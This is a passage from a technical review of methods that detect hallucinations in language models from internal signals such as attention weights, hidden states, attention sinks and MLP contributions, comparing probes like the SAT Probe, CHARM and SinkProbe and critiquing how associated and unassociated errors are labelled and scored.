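The last token's vectors then diverge more when more information about the subject has reached them. The researchers measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In early layers the similarity within each group was about 0.9, because the prompts share their wording. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated ones. When little information about the subject reaches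 the last token, its vector still mostly reflects the template. The model also concentrates probability on a few names for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but spreads it over many for unassociated ones.

Two groups with similar scatter can still be separable, because even widely scattered groups can lie on opposite sides of a plane. The silhouette coefficient measures separation more directly. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to the other. For Llama, it was 0.40 between unassociated hallucinations and correct answers, and 0.002 between associated hallucinations and correct answers. However, the coefficient weighs all dimensions of the vectors, so a trained probe could still separate associated hallucinations from correct answers using a few useful dimensions among thousands.

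Popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, explains much of the difference. For the least popular subjects, 94 per cent of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1 per cent were associated ones. For the most popular subjects, associated hallucinations made up 14 per cent of all answers and about 29 per cent of the errors. A model is therefore less likely to be wrong about popular subjects, but its errors about them are more likely to resemble correct recall.

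### What the detectors catch

The researchers trained each detector on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested it on 200 of each, with five random splits. They used probes on the vectors at the last subject token, on the attention weights from the last token to the subject, and on the last token's vector in the final layer. They compared these with the answer's probability and the subject's page views, which need no access to the network's vectors, and ran a smaller test of how well five sampled answers to the same prompt agree. The AUROCs for Llama-3 8B were:

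| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's vectors | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Last token's vector | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

All six detect unassociated hallucinations well, but page views alone reach 0.87, so much of the probes' success may come from detecting obscure names. On associated hallucinations, the best probe reaches 0.69, and attention is only slightly above chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.63. In Mistral, the interval for attention starts at 0.50. The probability of the answer scores 0.46 there, so the model was on average slightly more confident in its associated errors than in its correct answers.

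A detector with an AUROC of 0.69 is hard to use in practice. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 60 per cent of the associated hallucinations in its test and wrongly flagged 32 per cent of the correct answers. At those rates, it would flag about 845 of Llama's 1,406 associated hallucinations and 1,125 of its 3,506 correct answers, so most of its warnings would be false. For unassociated hallucinations, the equivalent probe caught 87 per cent and wrongly flagged 7.5 per cent of the correct answers.

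The relation comes before the name in these prompts, so the subject probe, unlike KEEN, can pick up what the prompt asks for. This may be why the probe outperformed attention on associated errors, but its score of 0.65 is still weak.

A benchmark that mixes both kinds of error can hide this weakness. Since AUROC is an average over pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the overall score of a fixed detector is a weighted average of its scores on the two kinds:

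$$\text{AUROC} = p\,A_{\text{assoc}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{unassoc}}$$

where $p$ is the associated share of the errors. The following figures are estimates that put Llama's scores into this formula, first with its overall share of 16 per cent and then with the 29 per cent for the most popular subjects:

| Signal | 16% of errors associated | 29% of errors associated |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's vectors | 0.87 | 0.83 |
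| Attention to the subject | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Last token's vector | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The estimated fall is only 0.03 to 0.05. At a share of 16 per cent, attention would still score about 0.85 even if it did no better than chance on associated hallucinations. An overall AUROC in the 0.80s is therefore almost no evidence of how well a detector handles them. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of hallucination separately.

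The estimates are probably too high. They combine the scores of detectors trained separately on each kind of hallucination, while a user would have one detector for both. In the paper, probes that scored about 0.9 on unassociated hallucinations alone scored about 0.8 on a mixed set. The formula also assumes that each detector does as well on popular subjects as on the whole dataset. A probe that works partly by recognising obscure names would do worse in a group where every name is well known.

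### How far the labels decide the result

The labels come from blocking the same attention that the attention probe reads. An error counts as unassociated if the output hardly changes when the model cannot attend to the subject, so the attention weights unsurprisingly help to identify such errors. Cheang and colleagues concede this for their findings on attention flow and offer other evidence. The strongest is that the same contrast appears in measurements that do not involve this attention, namely the subject's vectors in the early layers, its page views and the agreement between sampled answers.

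The threshold between associated and unassociated hallucinations is also a choice. Suppose five correct answers shift by 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.60 when the researchers block attention to the subject. If the threshold is the average, 0.30, a wrong answer with a shift of 0.28 counts as unassociated, although it depends on the subject more than three of the five correct answers do. A lower threshold would raise the share of associated hallucinations and would probably make the unassociated ones easier to detect, since only those that depend least on the subject would remain.

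More important, Cheang and colleagues split the wrong answers at the threshold but keep all the correct ones together. Some correct answers must fall below the average, perhaps because they were lucky guesses. Suppose half of the correct answers lie above the threshold and half below, and that correct and wrong answers on the same side have the same distribution of shifts. A detector that used only the shift would then score 0.75 on unassociated hallucinations, because a correct answer from above the threshold always has a larger shift than they do, and one from below has a larger shift half of the time.

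The same detector would score 0.25 on associated hallucinations, and a trained probe could turn this into 0.75 by learning the opposite rule, that very strong dependence on the subject signals an error. So sorting only the errors can produce a fair score on both kinds without any information about truth. The measured 0.92 for attention on unassociated errors is well above 0.75, but some of the 0.65 and 0.69 on associated errors could come from the sorting. If so, the objection would be stronger than the table suggests. A cleaner test would compare associated hallucinations only with correct answers above the threshold, and unassociated ones only with correct answers below it.

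The label "associated" also covers more than recall of stored facts. If a model invents a father's name that suits the subject's apparent nationality, blocking the subject's name will change the output, even though the model may have stored no facts about the person. But if this were common, associated hallucinations should occur often among obscure subjects, and they made up only 1 per cent of the answers there.

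Finally, the experiments support a narrower conclusion than the original title suggests, because they cover only two base models, short prompts and a few probes that read the network before it has produced an answer. The network may still hold information about truth, since the probe in *Inside-Out* succeeded when it read the hidden state after a candidate answer, though having that answer in the prompt may have helped.

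### Associations that researchers planted

Other experiments test the objection without these labels by controlling which associations a model learns. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. They linked certain surnames to certain attributes, so that a person's attribute followed from the surname with probability $\rho$ and was otherwise random. They then trained small GPT-2-style models on some of the profiles and tested five kinds of detector, including linear probes and an attention-based score.

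Some detectors worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but their AUROCs dropped sharply as $\rho$ rose towards 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues further trained SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, on the invented profiles.

For a person the model has never seen, some of this failure is unavoidable. At $\rho = 0.9$, a guess from the surname is right at least nine times in ten. The right and wrong guesses come from the same computation on the same kind of name, and nothing in the network depends on which attribute the person really has, so no internal detector could separate them. Obama's birthplace is different because a model may have stored "Honolulu" as well, and a detector might pick up the competition between the two cities.

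Researchers can't set $\rho$ in existing models, so Wang and colleagues used overlap between Wikipedia articles as a substitute. They divided the number of articles that mention both the question's entities and those in the model's answer by the number that mention either. If the question's entity appears in 40 articles, the answer's in 60 and both in 20, the score is 20/80, or 0.25. They sorted SimpleQA questions into five groups by this score. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, all the detectors got worse as the overlap rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, whose internal values the researchers did not examine, expressed more confidence in their answers and repeated them more consistently when the overlap was high.

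This evidence supports the objection well because it comes from newer models and a different dataset. But overlap in Wikipedia is also a sign that an answer is true. Grouping the questions by overlap prevents every detector from using this sign, so some decline would occur even if every group had the same kind of errors.

Tong and colleagues showed that repetition in training can shift a model's choice. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in a fifth, then trained three models further on texts about them. They repeated one of the shared facts more often for one person in each pair. The more often they repeated it, the more the fact shifted the model towards that person, although it was true of both. The shift, measured as a difference in log-probability, rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3 and from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5, but only from 0.002 to 0.064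 in Llama-3.2.

They also found such lopsided associations behind right answers. When they asked a model to describe two scientists who share an attribute, it mentioned the attribute much more often for one than for the other. The gap averaged 34 percentage points for questions the model had got wrong and 32 points for those it had got right. A strong association is therefore no sign of an error, because the answer depends on whether the rest of the question outweighs it.

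### Why the shares differ so much

In Yu and colleagues' rank test, 77.9 per cent of Llama-2's errors were extraction failures, while Cheang and colleagues class only 16 per cent of Llama-3's errors as associated. Both groups sound like errors in which the model knows something about the subject and still goes wrong, but the two tests look at different things. The rank test asks whether the true object ranked high at the subject's tokens. The blocking test ignores the true object and asks whether the model's wrong answer depended on the subject. An error can therefore fall into any of four combinations, shown here with invented cases:

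| | Wrong answer depends strongly on the subject (associated) | Wrong answer depends weakly on the subject (unassociated) |
|---|---|---|
| True object ranks high (extraction failure) | The model gives Chicago as a politician's birthplace, and Honolulu ranks 60th at his name | The model answers "English" for almost everyone, and "French" ranks high for almost every name |
| True object ranks low (enrichment failure) | The model names an actor's famous co-star as his wife, and his real wife never ranks high | The model makes up a father for a person it has never encountered |

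The rank test's 1 per cent limit is lenient, while the blocking test's threshold is strict because a wrong answer must depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does.

The prompts also widen the gap. Yu and colleagues asked about languages, countries and manufacturers, some of which can rank high for almost any subject. Cheang and colleagues asked mainly for the names of relatives, which have thousands of possible answers that are rarely prominent. Llama-2 got half of its prompts right and Llama-3 only 29 per cent of its own, so the questions about relatives were harder or concerned more obscure people. Within Cheang and colleagues' data, the share of errors classed as associated ran from about 1 per cent for the least popular subjects to 29 per cent for the most popular, so the choice of subjects alone can change the result by a large factor.

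A third definition, which counts a fact as known if the model can state it when asked directly, gives a different share. *Scientist QA* questions ask a model to choose between two people, one of whom a fact in the question rules out. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), one configuration of Claude answered separate questions about both underlying facts correctly for 76 per cent of the items. It still chose the wrong person in 19 per cent of those cases, and these mistakes made up 61 per cent of all its errors. Errors in which a model got both underlying facts wrong were at most 5.5 per cent of the total. This definition is closer to the rewording tests of Kim and colleagues than to either of the internal tests.

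The percentages therefore do not estimate one underlying quantity, and it would be wrong to treat all extraction failures as associated errors by putting 77.9 per cent into the formula for mixed errors. The true share matters, however, because if 78 per cent of errors were associated, the estimate for attention would fall to about 0.65 and the estimate for the answer's probability to 0.57. The current evidence is consistent with almost any share between these extremes, depending on the model, the questions and how well known the subjects are.

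### Detectors for confident errors

Some researchers report internal signals that seem too accurate for the objection to hold. *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 for probes, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for output-based methods. It finds the signal in only three to eight dimensions of the model's vectors. Steering along the probe's learned direction changed error rates by 10.9 percentage points, while steering along random directions had no effect.

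A probe can get scores like these and still detect associated hallucinations poorly, as long as such errors are rare in the test. If a probe were perfect on all other errors and scored 0.69 on associated ones, its overall AUROC would be $1 - 0.31p$, where $p$ is the share of errors that are associated. It could reach 0.80 with $p$ as high as 65 per cent, but 0.97 only with $p$ below 10 per cent. A high score on a dataset full of associated errors would be evidence against Cheang and colleagues.

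*D-Score* (2026) targets only errors with a low "internal truth belief", meaning the probability that an ideal probe with access to all of the network's values would give to the claim. This excludes associated hallucinations to which such a probe would give a high probability.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, instead went after errors that a model makes confidently and repeatedly. Their idea is that a fact learned from many different texts has broad support in the parameters, while a memorised error rests on a few of them and is more fragile. To test an answer, they compute its gradient, a vector that shows how small changes to the last layer's parameters would affect the answer's probability. They then add random noise to the vectors of the question's tokens and compute the gradient again. The score is

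$$S = \lVert g \rVert \,\big(1 - \cos(g, g')\big)$$

where $g$ is the gradient before the noise, $g'$ the gradient after it, and $\cos$ their cosine similarity. A gradient of length 2 that barely turns, with a similarity of 0.9, gives 0.2, while one of length 5 with a similarity of 0.4 gives 3.0. A high score signals an error.

For the hardest test, Liew and colleagues drew five answers to each question and kept only the questions where the answers agreed. On these, the method's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78 for Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on three sets of questions. It beat the best of six other methods every time, though the margin ranged from 0.005 to 0.12. The results also depend on the amount of noise. Liew and colleagues report a variation of less than 2 per cent, but on one full dataset the method's AUROC for Llama-2 ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 across the four noise levels they tried.

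This method may not help much with associated hallucinations. It looks for errors that rest on a few odd examples, and the researchers warn that it may flag true but rare facts for the same reason. But many different texts support the link between Obama and Chicago, so the answer "Chicago" might look as robust as a true fact, which it would be if the question were about his career. Liew and colleagues did not sort their errors by dependence on the subject, so their scores don't show how well the method detects this kind of error.

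Tong and colleagues' detector is closer to what the objection calls for. It removes part of the question and observes which way the answer moves. In their account, a question activates several associations, or "keys", and the model's choice between the right answer $y_r$ and the wrong one $y_w$ depends on which key wins:

$$\frac{P(y_r)}{P(y_w)} \propto \frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)} \cdot \frac{P(x \mid k_r)}{P(x \mid k_w)}$$

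$\pi(k)$ is how common a key was in training, and $P(x \mid k)$ is how strongly the question $x$ is associated with it. Suppose the wrong key was three times as common as the right one, but the question is twice as strongly associated with the right key. If nothing else matters, the odds in favor of the right key are 1/3 × 2, or 2 to 3, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4.

One test question describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no link to a group called the All-Stars, and asks whether he is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The model wrongly chose Clapton, who did play with the All-Stars. The detector finds the phrase that most affects the model's preference between the two candidates, removes it and asks again. If the record label led the model to choose Clapton, removing it leaves the clause about the All-Stars, which favours Stewart, so the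 answer should change. Had the model chosen Stewart because of that clause, removing it would leave only the label, which fits both men, and the model should become undecided.

The detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 on Scientist QA questions whose underlying facts the model had learned, so the errors there are much like the Obama example. This score is far above the 0.58 to 0.69 of Cheang and colleagues' probes, but the tasks differ. The detector must be given the two candidate answers in advance and needs a question with several informative phrases. "Barack Obama was born in the city of" includes no rival answer and has hardly any phrase to remove except the name. A developer could let the model propose alternatives, such as Chicago and Honolulu, but removing "born" would leave a question that both cities fit.

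The method also depends on the model being able to give the right answer once the stronger association is removed, so Tong and colleagues recommend it for errors in which part of the question misleads the model. They find that measures of uncertainty work better for unstable answers, and they recommend checking the claim against outside evidence when the model has learned something false.

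## Detection beyond short factual prompts

The SAT Probe works in an easy setting. The prompt is short and ends just before the answer, the researchers know which tokens name the subject, the answer takes only a few tokens, and the network's internal values are open to inspection. Ordinary use of a chatbot usually breaks at least one of these conditions. Suppose a user asks for a biography of Marta Lind, an invented chemist, and the model writes:

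> Marta Lind was born in Bergen in 1931. She studied chemistry in Paris, where she met the painter Erik Dahl. His portrait of her now hangs in Lyon.

### Finding the subject in a paragraph

To check this paragraph claim by claim, the SAT Probe would need to know where each answer begins, which token the model predicted it from, and which earlier tokens the answer has to fit:

| Answer | Token that predicts it | Subject | Other constraints |
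|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | "in" | Marta Lind | none |
| 1931 | the next "in" | Marta Lind | none |
| chemistry | "studied" | "She" (Marta Lind) | none |
| Paris | "in" | "She" (Marta Lind) | she studied chemistry there |
| Erik Dahl | "painter" | "she" (Marta Lind) | a painter whom she met in Paris |
| Lyon | "in" | "His portrait of her" | by Erik Dahl, of Marta Lind |

The claims about Lind's birth look much like the prompts in the recall studies, but in the claims about her education, the nearest word for the subject is a pronoun. The model may already have copied information about Lind to "She", so the token before "Paris" could get it from there and pay little attention to "Lind". A program that links pronouns to names could add every mention of Lind to the constraint tokens, including the one in the user's request. But the SAT Probe's maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens,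 so claims about a person mentioned ten times would seem better supported than claims about a person mentioned once. The portrait has no name, so its constraint tokens would have to cover two people.

Long texts also change the attention weights. A token near the end of a 500-token biography divides its attention among far more tokens than one at the end of a 20-token prompt. If the SAT Probe was trained on short prompts, almost any weight late in a biography could look weak by comparison.

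An early error can also lead to others. If the model wrongly writes that Lind studied in Paris instead of Oslo, it may then name a painter who fits Paris. Strong attention to "Paris" would only show that the model had relied on its own mistake.

Long texts also need stricter thresholds. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of true claims, each independently. A biography with 20 true claims then has a 64 per cent chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of at least one warning. KEEN avoids much of this problem by predicting one accuracy for the whole biography, but it can't identify which claims are false.

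### Learning from all the attention weights

A detector can avoid having to find the subject by taking in the attention between all tokens and learning which parts of it matter. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a detector, CHARM, which treats a text as a graph whose nodes are its tokens. An edge links token $i$ to an earlier token $j$ if at least one head gives $j$ more than 0.05 of $i$'s attention. The edge carries the attention weights from every head in every layer (1,024 numbers for a model like Llama-2 7B), with weights of 0.05 or less set to zero. Each node carries the token's attention to itself and, in one version, its hidden state from one layer.

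A small neural network then updates the vector $h_i$ of each token in one to three rounds:

$$h_i^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{up}\Big(h_i^{(t)},\; \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \mathrm{msg}\big(h_j^{(t)},\, \alpha_{i,j},\, p_{i,j}\big)\Big)$$

$N(i)$ is the set of earlier tokens that $i$ has an edge to, $\alpha_{i,j}$ holds the weights on the edge, and $p_{i,j}$ marks whether $j$ belongs to the prompt or the response. Training adjusts the functions "msg" and "up". A final function computes a score for each token from its vector, or one score for the whole response from the average of all the vectors.

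In the biography, "She" might attend to "Lind", and the "in" before "Paris" might then attend to "She". The vector at "in" can therefore reflect the attention from "She" to "Lind", but the SAT Probe misses such indirect routes.

Frasca and colleagues tested CHARM on answers and news summaries that the chat version of Llama-2 7B had drawn from supplied documents, scoring each token. On answers from Mistral 7B Instruct, they scored whole responses. These came from Movies, which tests factual recall, WinoBias, which tests for bias in how a model resolves pronouns, and a set of maths problems. The AUROCs were:

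| Data | CHARM, attention only | CHARM, attention and hidden state | Best probe on hidden states | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with documents | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Movies | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| WinoBias | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Maths problems | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

CHARM beat the other detectors on every dataset, though often narrowly and only in its better version. Its token-level scores are less useful than they look because false tokens are rare. On the news summaries, its average precision across thresholds was only 0.23, so at a typical threshold most of the tokens it flags would be correct.

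On Movies, CHARM also beat semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. Semantic entropy scored 0.70 and took 5.9 seconds per answer, while CHARM took well under a millisecond once the attention weights were available.

The researchers claim that CHARM subsumes earlier detectors based on attention, and they prove this for two. One is Lookback Lens, which compares a response token's average attention to the prompt, $P$, with its average attention to the earlier response, $R$:

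$$\frac{P}{P+R}$$

If $P$ is 0.002 and $R$ is 0.006, the ratio $P/(P+R)$ is 0.25, and this low value suggests that the model is relying on its own text instead of the document. The other detector, LLM-Check, averages the logarithm of the attention that each token gives itself. The proofs show that some setting of CHARM's functions can reproduce each detector as closely as one likes, but not that training will find that setting. When trained on Natural Questions and tested on the news summaries, Lookback Lens scored 0.69 and CHARM 0.64. CHARM did better in the other direction, scoring 0.66 against 0.62.

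The proofs do not cover the SAT Probe. Frasca and colleagues group it with methods that read hidden states, and they do not compare CHARM with it. The version of CHARM they tested could not reproduce the SAT Probe because, to save computation, they removed all edges between prompt tokens, including those from the last prompt token to the subject. CHARM does receive attention from the answer's tokens to the subject, but its input does not identify which tokens belong to the subject.

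The same study tested two simpler detectors on Movies, where a model has to recall facts. One averages the attention that each token gives to itself and to the tokens it has edges to, and feeds the result to a logistic regression. It scored 0.55, barely above chance. The other averages only the attention that these tokens give to themselves, and it scored 0.79, almost as high as CHARM. So the amount of attention between tokens was a poor guide to errors in factual recall, at least when averaged over the subject and all other words together. These results don't show whether attention to the subject alone would have done better.

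### Attention sinks

Models give much of their attention to tokens with little meaning, which researchers call attention sinks. The strongest sink is usually a marker that opens the text, but spaces and punctuation can also be sinks. Earlier work suggests that they serve a purpose, because a head that attends to a sink mixes less information between the other tokens. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* presents a detector, SinkProbe, that relies on sinks alone. For each head, it calculates the average attention that token $i$ receives from itself and all later tokens:

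$$s_i^{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} A_{u,i}^{\ell,h}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and answer together. (The paper divides by $T-i$, one less than the number of terms.) Suppose a text has three tokens. The first gives all its attention to itself, the second gives 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to itself, and the third gives 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15 to the three in order. The sink scores are 0.9, 0.075 and 0.15. SinkProbe keeps only the few largest scores from each head, such as 0.9 and 0.15, and uses them in a logistic regression to predict whether the answer is wrong. The regression's input does not include which tokens the scores belong to, so the method does not need to find a subject.

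SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of four instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and seven datasets. On trivia questions, it scored 0.88 for both Phi-3.5 and Mistral-Nemo. Its margins over the next-best attention detector were mostly small. For Llama 3.2 3B on trivia, SinkProbe scored 0.835 and the runner-up 0.827, a gap smaller than the variation of about 0.017 in SinkProbe's scores between splits of the data.

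The paper argues that earlier attention detectors work partly because they indirectly detect sinks. One method's features equal the sink score minus the attention that a token gives itself. LLM-Check's score falls when a token attends to a sink, because that attention can't go to the token itself. Lookback Lens has no formula linking it to sinks, but a sink in the response shifts attention from the prompt to the response.

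The SAT Probe is missing from this comparison too, and the paper does not cite it, but sinks could affect it in the same way. Suppose a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the opening marker, 0.30 to "Lind" and 0.10 to other words. On another prompt the marker gets 0.80 and the rest of the attention keeps its proportions, so "Lind" gets 0.15. Less of the name's vector then reaches the last token, but the head still gives the name three times as much attention as the other words, so the drop need not mean that the model failed to recognise it. Leaving the marker out of the calculation would distinguish this kind of drop from a failure to recognise the name, because the name's share of the remaining attention is 0.75 on both prompts. Researchers could also give the SAT Probe the attention to the marker as an extra input and check whether attention to the name still adds anything.

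The most common sinks in SinkProbe's tests were special markers, spaces, punctuation and answer-format markers, and they still predicted errors well. An attention detector's success is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that attention to the subject is what matters. These results don't show that the SAT Probe depends on sinks, because it stops at the end of the prompt, while SinkProbe reads the complete answer, where the relevant sinks often are. After the first two or so, the strongest sinks increasingly came from the answer, especially in maths problems, and SinkProbe improved markedly when it used between two and five sinks per head.

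The size of the vectors that the heads copy seems to matter too. In the SinkProbe experiments, the layers the detector relied on most were often those where the size of the attention output vectors differed most between wrong and correct answers. The SinkProbe paper attributes this to the informative sinks having unusually large vectors, unlike ordinary sinks, which contribute little. It acknowledges that this is a correlation, and that testing whether the sinks cause errors would require manipulating them.

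### Dependence on a band of MLP layers

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) try to prevent errors while a model writes, before one false claim leads to others. They look again at the MLPs, which the recall account treats as a main store of facts. In three models, they switched off the MLPs in seven neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability of a correct trivia answer fell. It fell most for layers 12 to 18 of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and layers 20 to 26 of Mistral 7B. Switching off attention in the same way had a much smaller effect (3.9, compared with 9.6 for the MLPs, on a logarithmic scale).

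For any candidate token $v$, the signal is the difference that this band of layers makes:

$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{off}}(v)$$

where $p_{\text{off}}$ is the probability with the band switched off. In correct answers, the signal was high for answers, names and numbers and close to zero for function words such as "the". In wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, it spiked more often on the false parts than on the rest.

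The false parts of wrong answers depended on the MLPs more than the true parts did. If errors came mainly from facts that the model had never stored, one would expect the opposite. The result fits errors in which a strong association supplies the wrong answer, as in Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations. But the comparison covers every token in a wrong answer. The false parts probably consist mostly of names and other content words, for which the signal is high anyway, while the rest includes many function words. Comparing false names with true names would show how much of the difference is due to errors.

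The method uses the signal to choose between candidate tokens. It lowers a candidate's score by half of any amount by which $\delta$ exceeds 3, and adds a bonus of 0.3 if $\delta$ lies between 0.5 and 3. The researchers give the example of a question about which northern European country has had the best results in the PISA school tests since 2015. Llama names Finland, and the correct answer is Estonia. With invented probabilities, the calculation could look like this:

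| Candidate | Probability | Probability with the band off | $\delta$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.50 | 0.005 | 4.6 | −0.69 − 0.80 = −1.49 |
| Estonia | 0.30 | 0.04 | 2.0 | −1.20 + 0.30 = −0.90 |

Estonia now scores higher than Finland, although Finland scores higher under the model alone. A small probe predicts $\delta$ from the hidden state and the candidate's vector, which avoids running the network twice for every token. The whole method slows generation by only about 10 per cent.

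The researchers mainly evaluated the text that the model writes, not how well spikes separate true from false tokens. The most relevant test is writing biographies, scored with FActScore, which measures the share of claims that are true. Llama's score rose from 47.1 to 67.2 per cent, but Mistral's rose only from 47.0 to 47.9 and Qwen's from 40.7 to 40.8. For Mistral and Qwen, an ordinary search over several candidate continuations did slightly better.

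Much of Llama's gain may not come from the signal. In a pilot with 100 biographies, the method scored 57.8 without the penalty and bonus and 61.6 with both.

The signal also misses the guesses that KEEN and the SAT Probe detect best. A name that the model makes up for an unfamiliar person may depend little on the MLP band, and a candidate with a $\delta$ below 0.5 gets no bonus but is not penalized. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to use knowledge, and they designed it mainly to address failures to use it.

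### Answers from a supplied document

Many systems give the model a document, such as a search result, and ask it to answer from that text. Heavy reliance on stored knowledge instead of the document is then a warning sign. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability of each token in an answer among seven sources: the question, the document, the earlier part of the answer, the current token, the MLPs, the initial vector and the final rescaling step. It applies a version of the logit lens before and after each component and credits the component with the change in the token's probability. If an attention layer raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.25, attention gets 0.15. The method divides this among the heads, and then among the tokens according to their attention weights.

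Heavy reliance on the MLPs is normal for "of" but suspicious for a person's name, so the researchers average the contributions separately for nouns, numerals and other parts of speech. This is an easier alternative to finding the answer tokens in free text. A classifier uses the averages to predict whether the answer contradicts or departs from the document. On RAGTruth, a collection of document-based answers, its AUROC was 0.79 for Llama-2 7B, 0.87 for Llama-2 13B, 0.82 for Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.91 for Mistral 7B.

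The signals do not carry over between models. A large contribution from the rescaling step to numerals pointed to an error in Llama-2 7B but to a sound answer in the 13B version. The method also assumes that the document is correct, so it can't catch an error that the model copies faithfully from it. And because the method splits attention's contribution according to attention weights, it can attribute a contribution to an attention sink in the question even if the heads copy only a tiny vector from it.

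### Which models and tasks researchers have tested

All these methods need the network's internal values. Outsiders can't get these for commercial models available only through an interface, so they must rely on repeated answers or, where the company provides them, token probabilities. The model's developer could still use these detectors, but they need extra memory and computing time. For a text of 2,000 tokens, each of Llama-2 7B's 1,024 heads produces about two million attention weights. Storing the weights from all the heads at two bytes each takes about 4.1 gigabytes. CHARM's threshold removes about 90 per cent of the possible edges, and this hardly changed its accuracy in its tests. TPA takes about 20 seconds per answer in the researchers' implementation, which is too slow for checking answers while a user waits.

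The tested models are small by current standards. The tests of CHARM, SinkProbe, TPA and Ryu and colleagues' method use models with at most 13 billion parameters. The SAT Probe's tests went up to 70 billion, but only with Llama-2. The newest model is Qwen3 8B, which appears only in the tests on supplied documents. Chat-tuned models are well represented, since the tests of CHARM, SinkProbe and Ryu and colleagues' method all use them.

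Some evidence on long text comes from Frasca and colleagues, who trained CHARM on texts of up to about 1,200 tokens and tested it on texts of up to 2,700. Its AUROC was 0.745, almost the same as before. But these texts are news summaries, and much of their length probably comes from the article in the prompt. A long biography written from memory is a different problem because every sentence adds new claims and new subjects. *Look Before You Leap* comes closer because it uses biographies, but it tests a way to write fewer false claims rather than a detector that finds them.

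SinkProbe scored 0.81 to 0.85 on multi-step school maths problems. Most of these require calculation rather than recall, and each model got only 138 to 329 wrong. HotpotQA questions also need several steps, but TriLens's score on them doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact or failed to combine two that it had. Ryu and colleagues note that their method can't detect a chain of claims that are individually plausible but inconsistent with one another.

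Reasoning models are the largest gap. Suppose a model writes several paragraphs of reasoning, proposes "Bergen" as Lind's birthplace halfway through and repeats it in the final answer. When the model gives that answer, the last token can copy "Bergen" from the reasoning without attending to "Lind". Weak attention to the name would then not indicate whether recall had failed, so a detector would have to examine the point where "Bergen" first appeared. That point is harder to find than the answer to a short prompt, because the reasoning may also mention cities the model rejected.

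Other gaps would be easier to fill. Researchers could compare the SAT Probe with SinkProbe and CHARM on the same short factual questions, restoring the edges between prompt tokens that CHARM leaves out. They could also report separate scores for associated and unassociated hallucinations, which Cheang and colleagues recommend but neither the CHARM nor the SinkProbe study does. For biographies, they could test the SAT Probe after marking each claim's subject and answer tokens by hand. If it worked with these tokens but failed with tokens chosen by a program, the difficulty would lie in finding the subject rather than in the signal.
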